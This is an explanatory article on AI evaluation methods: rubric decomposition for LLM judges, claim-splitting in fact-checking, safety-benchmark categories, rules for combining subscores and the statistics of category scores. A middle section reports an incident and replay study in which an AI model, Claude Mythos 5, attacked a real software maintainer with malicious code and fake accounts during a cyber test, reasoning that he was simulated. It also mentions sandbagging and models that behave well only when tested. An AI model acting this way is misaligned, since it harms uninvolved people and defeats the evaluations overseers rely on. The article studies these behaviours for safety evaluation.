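where Δ = w₁μ₁ + … + wₘμₘ is the total signal and V is the variance of the total noise. (If V depends on which answer is better, the bound uses the larger value.) More signal lowers the bound. Correlated noise raises V, because criteria that make the same mistakes together can't cancel out one another's errors.

The effect is easiest to see when all m criteria have the same weight, edge μ and noise variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Then

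Δ² / V = m(μ² / σ²) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose μ² / σ² is one third. If the criteria are independent, going from 7 to 20 criteria lowers the bound on the error rate from 31% to 4%. With a correlation of 0.3, the same increase lowers it only from 66% to 61%, and adding more criteria can never bring it below 57%. These are upper limits, so the actual error rate may be lower. The bound also assumes that every criterion has a positive edge, which the criteria in a language model's first drafts often lack.

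To reduce double counting, Shen and colleagues set the weights by whitening, which re-expresses the criterion scores as uncorrelated combinations and weights each combination equally. Whitening needs only the scores, so nobody has to label which answers are better.

### Criteria written without seeing any answers

The researchers tested the method on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o acted as the judge and had to pick the better answer in each pair:

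| Criteria given to the judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% |
| Full method, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Full method, whitened weights | 73.3% |

The judge did worse with criteria written without seeing any answers than with no criteria, and worse than chance. Just showing the criteria writer some sample answers accounted for 11.2 of the 17.7 points that the full method gained over the judge with no criteria. But on a larger set of human preferences, criteria written after seeing samples still did slightly worse than no criteria (64.7% against 67.1%), while the full method reached 73.7%.

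The 73.3% accuracy came from using sample answers by both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With samples from GPT-4o alone, accuracy was 62.3%. The JudgeBench pairs were GPT-4o's attempts at hard problems, so criteria based on Gemini's solutions may have contained more of the right answers. If so, much of the gain came from a stronger model's help, and an evaluator without a stronger model should expect a smaller gain.

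The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round and then levelled off. With whitened weights, stopping after 5, 10, 15 or 20 rejections gave accuracies of 71.4%, 72.0%, 73.3% and 73.1%. With only 350 pairs, differences this small could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that 15 is the right limit.

Blind criteria sometimes do less damage, or even help. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without them on six sets of answer pairs. The criteria lowered accuracy on three sets, including JudgeBench (from 63.1% to 58.6%), and raised it on the other three. An evaluator can check whether the criteria help by running the judge with and without them on some pairs that people have already ranked.

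### A tree helps the writer more than the judge

Qian and colleagues also studied which parts of a rubric's design matter. They had a language model write its own criteria for 1,500 questions that already had criteria written by experts. The model wrote a flat list in one version and built a tree in the other, starting from broad qualities and dividing them.

The tree covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria, compared with 52.2% for the flat method, when one judge decided what counted as a match. With another judge, the figures were 43.9% and 42.1%. The tree also took more calls to the language model, so the researchers ran the flat method equally often and averaged the results. The tree then led by 0.6 percentage points with the first judge and 2.8 with the second. Pooling the criteria from all the flat runs would have been a stricter comparison, since several lists together can cover more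 than a single list. The advantage of trees is therefore plausible but small.

Using the tree to direct the judge made grading worse. The researchers edited correct answers to violate known criteria, then asked judges to find exactly those violations. When the judge first chose which branches looked suspicious and checked only the criteria inside them, it did worse than with a flat list in all six comparisons. The largest drop, from 23.9% with the flat list to 16.4% with the tree, came when the violations were spread across several branches. A judge that wrongly clears a branch never checks the criteria below it. If it opens a branch containing a violation 90% of the time, it opens both of two such branches only about 81% of the time.

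The headings were still useful as context. When the judge checked every criterion and could see the broader qualities above it, accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. An evaluator can therefore draft criteria as a tree, but the judge should check every one.

### Testing criteria on real answers

A criterion can look sensible and still be useless, because every answer meets it or because judges interpret it differently. Qian and colleagues asked the language model for valid criteria that would separate good answers from bad and that different judges would apply the same way, but this barely changed how the criteria behaved on 750 pairs of answers.

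They had more success when they tried candidate criteria on six practice answers of varying quality and kept those that worked best. But 17.8% of the revisions selected this way failed a check for validity on the task. For example, a criterion about using headings might happen to separate good answers from bad ones even though the user didn't ask for headings. Checking validity first and then testing on the practice answers removed the invalid criteria and kept part of the improvement. The average accuracy of the verdicts rose only slightly, from 48.1% to 49.9%, so even the best of these rubrics often failed to pick the better answer.

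The researchers built these findings into a method called ARTS-Hybrid. It expands the most important branch first, drafts several ways to divide it, and drops any that are unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. It then has two judges apply the remaining divisions to six practice answers. It chooses the division that best separates the answers, with a penalty for criteria that behave alike and a bonus when the judges agree.

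ARTS-Hybrid had the highest accuracy of five methods on five of the six sets. Its lead over a judge with no rubric ranged from 1.2 points on JudgeBench to 10.1 on a set of difficult chat questions. The researchers found little benefit from elaborate weighting. In a separate test, whitening lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 with another, so the 3.3-point gain that Shen and colleagues got from it seems less dependable.

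### PaperBench and the fifteen-minute rule

Evaluators can also stop splitting once each criterion is quick to grade. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers wrote the rubric for each paper with one of that paper's authors. They started from an outcome such as "the core contributions have been reproduced" and kept dividing it until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes.

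This produced 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements at the ends of the branches, called leaves, or about 416 per paper. Some concern whether the agent wrote the right code, some whether the code ran, and some whether the results match the paper. An agent that writes correct code but never runs it therefore gets partial credit.

In PaperBench's tree, each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, so splitting a requirement doesn't change its share of the total. A requirement worth 20% stays at 20% even if it has 50 leaves, which count for 0.4% each if their weights are equal. In a flat list of equally weighted criteria, splitting one criterion into five gives it five times the weight relative to the others.

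The 15-minute rule limits the size of each judgement but not the total work. At the full 15 minutes each, 416 leaves would take 104 hours to grade. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, and each rubric took several weeks to write. The researchers therefore used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to grade attempts. It cost about $66 per attempt and reached an F1 of 0.83 against expert grades.

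PaperBench's rule also doesn't depend on how well current models do. A leaf that every agent passes can stay as it is, because an expert can still check it quickly. Shen and colleagues instead split a criterion as soon as enough sample answers meet it, so better models lead to finer rubrics.

### Do separate criteria make better judgements?

Splitting a judgement into criteria can make the results depend less on which judge is used. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10, the two that disagreed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. When they used yes-or-no criteria instead, every pair of judges agreed on the rank of at least 14 models. After the researchers removed about a third of the criteria as uninformative or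 unreliable, all three judges agreed on all 16.

The last step is weaker evidence because the researchers used results from the same 16 models to decide which criteria to remove, but most of the improvement came before that step. The improvement shows that the judges agree with one another, which is useful for a public ranking, but judges can also agree on a bad set of criteria.

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers judged the quality of answers much better without separate criteria. The researchers generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers made some judgements using rubrics and others by comparing two answers. The comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while the rubric scores had one of 0.150.

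The difference is striking, but the test favoured overall comparison. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, points out that the researchers created the quality levels by prompting, which made all aspects of an answer better or worse together. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect this. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers either. The experiment also changed two things at once, since the lawyers with rubrics scored answers one at a time and the others saw them in pairs.

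### Omissions and the choice of what to split

Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that splitting a judgement can make omissions harder to notice. They cite Zhang (2026), *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, as evidence that holistic judges do better where completeness matters. Zhang's results support the narrower conclusion that a judge misses omissions when it splits the answer but catches them when it splits the reference.

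Zhang took 200 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several interpretations. For each one, the judge saw a complete answer copied from the reference and an incomplete one containing about half of its content. It had to label each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. One group of instructions told the judge to list the answer's claims and check each against the reference. Another asked for an overall judgement of correctness and completeness. A third told it to list the reference's claims and check whether the answer covered them. The table gives the share of correct labels:

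| Judge | Split the answer | Judge as a whole | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

When GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, it recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete. Everything in those answers was true, and the list of claims didn't include what they had left out. Splitting the reference instead puts the missing claims on the list, but it used 28–29% more text than the overall judgement. On a set of common misconceptions, where the bad answers were false instead of incomplete, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as judging it whole.

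The near-perfect results partly reflect how Zhang built the test. An answer counted as incomplete because it lacked half of the reference, and splitting the reference checks almost exactly that. Zhang then labelled 60 answers from three sets of questions by hand, and accepted nine of the half-answers as fully supported because what they did say was correct. One gave the date when the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified but omitted that Congress had passed it earlier. Under these looser labels the order reversed, with Opus getting 54 right by splitting the answer, 52 by judging it whole and 50 by splitting the reference. Differences of two answers, based on one person's labels, can't settle which method is better, but they do show that the result depends on how "complete" is defined.

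The first four criteria in the leap-year rubric list what the answer should contain, so they work like a split reference. Only "makes no false statement" requires checking each claim the answer makes. A very short answer would get full marks on a rubric made entirely of such checks.

### Splitting texts into claims for fact-checking

Automated fact-checkers often split a text into single claims, look up evidence for each, and combine the verdicts. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested whether this beats checking the text as a whole. They tried three ways of splitting, and the table below shows the two that differ most. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, while FActScore breaks the text into the smallest facts it can. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, for sentences from Wikipedia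 and answers from ChatGPT:

| Texts | Verifier | Whole text | VeriScore claims | FActScore claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and hurts strong ones. The pattern has exceptions. For example, using VeriScore claims raised GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy but lowered its F1. The finer FActScore split did worst in three of the four rows. It averaged 8.7 claims per ChatGPT answer, compared with 5.1 for VeriScore.

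Splitting a text into more claims gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a verifier is right about each true claim 95% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a text passes only if all its claims do. A true text with two claims then passes 90% of the time, and one with nine claims only 63% of the time. Hu and colleagues used a less strict rule for combining the verdicts, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

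Splitting can also introduce errors into the claims. From a text about a Russian fighter aircraft, one method extracted the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't name the aircraft or say what the factor affects. Other splits dropped essential context, repeated a fact or changed its meaning. When the researchers had a language model find and correct such errors, accuracy with FActScore claims on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. Much of the harm therefore came from fixable errors in how the text was split, rather than from splitting itself.

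Even well-chosen smaller claims need suitable evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. A model that judged each rumour whole had an F1 of 0.564. Its F1 rose to 0.627 when the researchers gave it the smaller claims, each with its own passage of evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every claim gave 0.587, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

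In both of those split versions, the model also received human annotators' labels for whether each smaller claim was true. Without these labels, the score for the version with separate evidence fell to 0.549, below the result for whole rumours. The experiment shows how much splitting could help if someone had already checked the smaller claims correctly, which a working fact-checker can't assume. On another dataset, where the smaller claims had neither labels nor separate evidence, splitting lowered F1 by 0.067.

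Extra questions can also distract the verifier. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of claims involving numbers, splitting lowered performance mainly because some questions concerned side issues and led the model's reasoning away from the disputed fact. Training a model to split texts to suit a particular verifier can help, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports better average results from this than from prompting alone. Splitting may not help a strong general model. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that it left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged at two to four times the cost, and recommended against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

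## Splitting safety results and combining the parts again

Safety evaluators who split a result into parts still have to combine them into an overall verdict, as a fact-checker does after checking each claim in a text. They can divide a result by type of harm, separate harmful answers from needless refusals, separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, or score each step of a harmful project separately. A method of combining the parts that suits one division can be dangerously wrong for another.

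### Lists of harms

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its 12 hazards. Five are physical, such as violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and five are nonphysical, such as hate and defamation. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some contexts, so an evaluator can leave them out where they don't apply. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) takes its categories from existing rules. It also checks how well three earlier benchmarks, including HarmBench, covered those categories.

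| Benchmark | Categories | Where they came from | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 | Consensus in an open working group, mostly of researchers and engineers | A common standard for industry, academia and regulators |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 45, covering 314 specific risks | 8 government regulations and 16 company policies | Testing models against what the rules prohibit |
| HarmBench | 7 | Four company policies and research on misuse | Testing whether prompts can elicit harmful output |

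Of the 45 categories in AIR-Bench, 21 appeared in at most one of the three earlier benchmarks. A model can therefore score well on a respected benchmark that has no questions about a harm named in some regulation.

The lists also group harms differently. HarmBench has a category for cybercrime, while AILuminate puts hacking under nonviolent crimes, together with fraud, theft and drug offences. Someone worried about hacking can't tell from AILuminate's subscore how a model handles it, and can't easily calculate a separate score because MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential to stop developers from tuning their models to them.

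Category names can also be misleading. In AILuminate, medical or legal advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and annotators don't check whether the advice is correct, so a chatbot that recommended the wrong dose and told the user to consult a doctor would normally pass. Annotators also mark an answer as unacceptable if it breaks the policy on any hazard, without having to say which. The subscore for hate is therefore the share of answers to prompts about hate that were marked unacceptable, whatever the hazard.

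AILuminate's official set has 1,000 prompts for every hazard, but real users don't spread their requests so evenly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real conversations, about 500 requests per million concerned self-harm and 1,400 were hateful or toxic. Per million requests, the model would therefore fail to refuse roughly 11 about self-harm and 69 hateful or toxic ones. The failure rate for hateful or toxic requests is about twice the rate for self-harm, but the estimated exposure is about six times as high.

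This estimate assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the ones in the benchmark. It also leaves out severity, even though 11 bad answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 69 insults.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A chatbot that refused every request would have no violations on AILuminate, because all of the benchmark's prompts are designed to elicit something harmful. Evaluators can add harmless requests to catch this, but they shouldn't average the scores for the two kinds of request. On a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, a model would score 50% if it refused everything or answered everything, and about 50% if it chose at random.

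The rates of harmful answers and needless refusals should be reported side by side, especially because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a trade-off between them. Anyone who combines them into one score has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and a poison helpline would reasonably choose a different number than a homework site.

### Ability and disposition

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of safety evaluation methods, distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do by default). Evaluators test a dangerous capability by giving the model tools and coaching to find out the most it can achieve, and test a propensity by giving it a choice and watching what it does. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction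 between capability evaluations and alignment evaluations.

Many scores mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. Grey and Segerie give the example of truthfulness, which requires both knowing the truth and reporting it honestly. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of questions and reports what it knows 90% of the time, so 54% of its answers are truthful. Its successor knows 80% of the answers but reports them only 75% of the time, so 60% of its answers are truthful. The successor scores higher on truthfulness even though it is less honest. An evaluator can separate these effects by finding questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, then asking the same questions in a setting where lying would help it.

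This mixture lets developers present gains in ability as gains in safety, deliberately or not. Grey and Segerie call this "safetywashing". A developer could do it with BBQ, the stereotype test that Ai2 found to track reasoning.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can also reflect a model's disposition, because the model may deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. Whether ability or disposition matters more depends on the threat. A criminal who can download a model may be able to train away its refusals, so its ability matters more. A model can do harm on its own initiative only if it has both the ability and the disposition.

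### Splitting one incident into possible causes

In July 2026, UK AISI tested how well AI models could break into computer networks by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

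A single label such as "unsanctioned attack" doesn't identify the cause, and different causes need different remedies. Mythos 5 may have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise, since it called the people it targeted "personas". It may have been unable to tell that the attack was harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and gone ahead anyway. The test may also have led it to attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to separate these explanations by replaying the incident. A model on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to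 the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary, while another AI model simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

The clarifications did not change the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, so a lack of information about the target cannot by itself explain the behavior.

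The researchers also questioned the model directly, starting from the same summaries. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so it could recognise the harm when asked. An evaluation with only such questions would have shown good judgement and missed the dangerous conduct.

These comparisons don't show what Mythos 5 believed while it was attacking. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers also asked it about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The replays controlled the information the model received, but its conclusions from that information could still change.

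Another version of the replay added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, and Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. An explicit ban worked much better than any amount of information about who would suffer. The test itself was partly to blame for the original attacks. Cyber Daily reports that the original tasks were misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which UK AISI said pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. UK AISI also said it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Such an instruction would probably have prevented most of these attacks, but 3 attacks in 25 runs is still far too many.

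Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", which means accepting bad arguments because they allow the task to continue. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, but such a file is just as likely to be there if a human programmer uses an assistant. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking this person was the intended solution. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

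The researchers found invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they treat this one-sidedness as a sign of motivation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer was real, and arguments for a false conclusion are usually bad whether or not the model is motivated. A control in which the target was simulated and attacking it would spoil the task could show whether the bias follows the model's interests or just favours "simulated".

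The gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the question they are asked. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them. When Anthropic investigated other incidents in September 2026, it found both biased reasoning about whether the internet was real and recklessness in pursuit of a task. A developer who corrected only the reasoning might get a model that describes its situation accurately but still attacks.

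### How far a model gets, and why it stops

A safety evaluator can also record how far a model gets. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident and tracked five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why other runs stopped short:

| Model | Runs that reached the final stage | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
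|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score in the middle column for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of an obstacle, so a more capable successor with the same disposition might well continue. Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that would still apply if the attack were easy. The researchers call these classifications indicative because many runs contained a mixture of reasons.

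Opus 5.5's result needs to be split further by whether the model suspected that its alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. They may attack less because their training improved, or because they recognise the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

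A model can reach a later stage without completing every earlier one. Opus 4.8 influenced a human reviewer in 6% of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in 8%, so some attempts skipped the reviewer. An evaluator who treats every recorded stage as necessary will underestimate a model that skips one. Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, and might have gone further with more.

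### Average, minimum, product and veto

Suppose the parts of a result have success rates p₁, p₂, …, pₘ. Four common rules for combining them are:

- the average, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m, possibly with weights
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the rates
- the product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ
- a veto, under which the whole passes only if every part reaches its own threshold

An average suits parts that can make up for one another, such as a mixed workload in which a success on one task offsets a failure on another. Steps that must all succeed can't do this. Take a hypothetical harmful project with four necessary steps, at which a model succeeds 95%, 95%, 95% and 10% of the time. The average is 0.74, which suggests a dangerous model. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is

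0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.09.

Whether the steps are independent matters little in this example, because the whole project can't succeed more often than its weakest step, which puts its chance of success between 0 and 10%. Independence matters much more when the rates are similar. Four steps at 50% each give a product of 6%, but if the model either completes all four or fails all four in each run, the true figure is 50%. Evaluators can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step only in runs where the earlier steps succeeded, since the product of those rates is exact. Giving the model an expert's finished work at the start of each step takes fewer runs, but may overstate the model's ability, because its own earlier work could be harder to build on.

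The reassuring 9% also assumes that the model works alone, has one way to do the weak step and gets one attempt. Changing any of these assumptions changes the result:

| Situation | Success at the weak step | Success of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one attempt | 10% | 9% |
| A second route that works 60% of the time if the first fails | 64% | 55% |
| Up to ten independent attempts | 65% | 56% |
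| A person does the step and succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 77% |

Repeated attempts help less if the model keeps making the same mistake, and not at all if the first failure alerts the police. Human help is harder to dismiss. Suppose the person who can do the weak step 90% of the time would succeed at each of the other three only 20% of the time. Alone, that person would complete the project 0.7% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9), compared with 77% with the model's help. The model looks harmless when tested alone on the complete project, yet it makes this person about a hundred times more likely to succeed. A step-by-step threat model should therefore include who is using the model and what they can already do.

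The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a model answers 5% of harmful requests and a separate filter misses 10% of those answers, 0.5% of harmful requests get an answer past the filter, provided the failures are independent. If the same disguised requests get past both the model and the filter, the rate can be as high as 5%. Evaluators should test the two together on the same requests before multiplying their failure rates.

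### Tasks that need two skills

*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested which rule fits a task that draws on two skills at once, using 17 models from 2024. Its benchmark, CrossEval, has 100 prompts for each of seven skills, such as coding and image recognition, and 100 for each of seven pairs of skills. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 100.

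In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two separate skills differed by more than three points. Its score on tasks that needed both skills was below both separate scores in 38 of these cases, and between them but nearer the weaker skill in the other 20. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 56.8 for reasoning, 51.0 for image recognition and 49.9 for tasks that needed both. The lower of the two separate scores predicts the 49.9 better than their average (53.9) does. The scores are ratings of quality rather than probabilities, so multiplying them, which would give 29, has no clear meaning.

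The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. In 25 of the 58 cases, the combined task was Spanish with reasoning or Spanish with image recognition, and its prompts were translations of the reasoning or image prompts. Spanish was the stronger skill in all 25, so the combined prompts asked the same questions as the weaker skill's prompts, and similar scores are unsurprising. In the other 33 cases, the combined score was still below both individual scores about two thirds of the time, including in all 11 cases of coding with long documents. Combined tasks may be harder, though the researchers tried to match the difficulty.

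They also changed the models' instructions to improve one skill at a time. Instructions aimed at image recognition raised Haiku's image score by 3.7 points and its combined score by 4.6, even though its reasoning score fell. Instructions aimed at reasoning raised the reasoning score by 2.9 points but lowered the image score by 1.0 and the combined score by 3.5. With 100 prompts per score, some of this is probably noise, but the results fit the idea that the weaker skill limits the combined score.

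These models are from 2024, so anyone assessing a current model should test combined tasks directly. For safety, this matters most when two abilities are more dangerous together. Grey and Segerie give the example of a model that can both deceive people and recognise when it is being tested, so it could behave well only during tests.

### Why a severe category should stay separate

Statistics can favour merging a category that a safety evaluator needs to keep separate. The HarmBench audit found that going from three groups to seven hardly improved predictions, but a rare category has little effect on overall prediction scores. If weapons requests make up 1% of a benchmark, and giving them their own dimension cuts the log-loss on them from 0.70 to 0.10, the overall log-loss falls by only 0.006. The audit's results varied by about that much from one random split to another.

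Merging would hide something important. Suppose a benchmark has 990 prompts about harassment and 10 about weapons capable of mass killing. A model that fails 10 harassment prompts and a model that fails all 10 weapons prompts both score 99%. Even if the two kinds of failure usually go together across models, the next model may be an exception, and a single exception could be catastrophic. A category deserves separate reporting if a failure in it would change the decision, however well the other categories usually predict it. (Ten prompts are too few for this purpose, since a model that fails 10% of such requests would pass all ten about a third of the time.)

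Yu and colleagues recommend measuring risk as severity times likelihood. Evaluators would then keep a single number that gives worse harms more weight, but someone has to choose the weights, because a severity of 5 is rarely five times as bad as a severity of 1. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 included a principled reason for the levels chosen.

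A veto needs only a threshold for each category, so nobody has to decide how many insults are as bad as one weapon recipe. But false alarms accumulate. If an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each threshold by chance, and the errors are independent, it will fail at least one of 12 thresholds 46% of the time and at least one of 45 thresholds 90% of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep vetoes for the few categories where a failure would be intolerable, test those with many more items, and average or list the scores for the rest.

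### Choosing the categories after seeing the results

A developer who has seen the results can choose both the split and the rule for combining the categories to make a model look better. Suppose model P passes 99% of harassment prompts, 98% of self-harm prompts, 97% of fraud prompts and 80% of weapons prompts, while model Q passes 93% of each. P has the higher average (93.5% versus 93%), but Q has the higher minimum (93% versus 80%). If every category has to reach 90%, only Q passes.

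P's developer could advertise the average, or merge fraud and weapons into a sensibly named category such as "serious crime". If the test has 900 fraud prompts and 100 weapons prompts, P passes 95.3% of the merged category. P then clears the 90% threshold in every category, without the developer publishing an incorrect figure.

Leaving out categories can also change the overall result. AILuminate lets evaluators drop its contextual hazards, which is reasonable for sexual content in a service for adults. Dropping that category from a children's product's evaluation after a poor score would abuse the same rule. Because the intended use determines whether an exclusion is reasonable, the developer should state that use and any exclusions before running the test.

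Evaluators can close most of the remaining loopholes by committing to the thresholds and the combining rule in advance. If they later discover a danger that nobody foresaw, they should add a category for it, even after the results are in. Publishing the results for both the original and the new categories lets readers undo a merge and see how much the change affected the verdict.

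## Testing whether a category deserves its own score

A category can be important to a decision and still have a subscore too unreliable to use. Even a reliable subscore may be redundant if the total already predicts it. Before publishing a subscore, an evaluator should therefore check that it is reliable enough and that it adds information beyond the total.

### How many items a category needs

If a model passes a share p of n independent items, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p) / n). This is roughly how much the score would vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar items. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large (1.96 times). For a model that passes 70% of its items, the margins are:

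| Items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ± 3 points |
| 100 | ± 9 points |
| 20 | ± 20 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. With 20 items, a model that scores 70% could easily have a true success rate of 50% or 85%. Comparing two categories is harder because both scores are uncertain. With 100 items in each, the margin of error for the difference is about 13 points.

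These margins are valid only if the items are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may fail them all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends grouping related questions into clusters and adjusting the standard error for them. On popular evaluations, the adjusted error could be more than three times the unadjusted one. At three times the error, 900 related items give about the same precision as 100 independent ones.

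Running each item several times reduces a category's margin of error less than it seems to. Suppose a category has 20 items, and the model nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others. If the pass rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 39 points, running every item once gives a margin of error of 20 points, and running each ten times lowers it only to 17. An evaluator who treated the 200 answers as 200 separate items would report a margin of 6 points.

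More items don't correct a biased grader either. A judge that passes a tenth of the answers it should fail will still do so on a larger test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from a judge's raw scores, which it describes as common practice.

### False alarms across many categories

Suppose a model is equally good at everything, and an evaluator tests 50 independent categories for weakness at the 5% level. On average 2.5 of them will look weak by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

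Statisticians have several corrections for this, all based on p-values. A category's p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the category were no weaker than the rest. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 50 tests a category needs a p-value of 0.001 or less to be flagged. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the first with 0.05/50, the second with 0.05/49 and so on, and flags categories until a p-value is too high. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same order but compares the kth p-value with k × 0.05/50. It finds the last p-value that is low enough, then flags that category and every one before it.

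In the invented example below, the other 45 categories all have p-values above 0.05:

| Category | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.00102 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.00104 | 0.003 |
| D | 0.0038 | 0.0010 | 0.00106 | 0.004 |
| E | 0.0120 | 0.0010 | 0.00109 | 0.005 |

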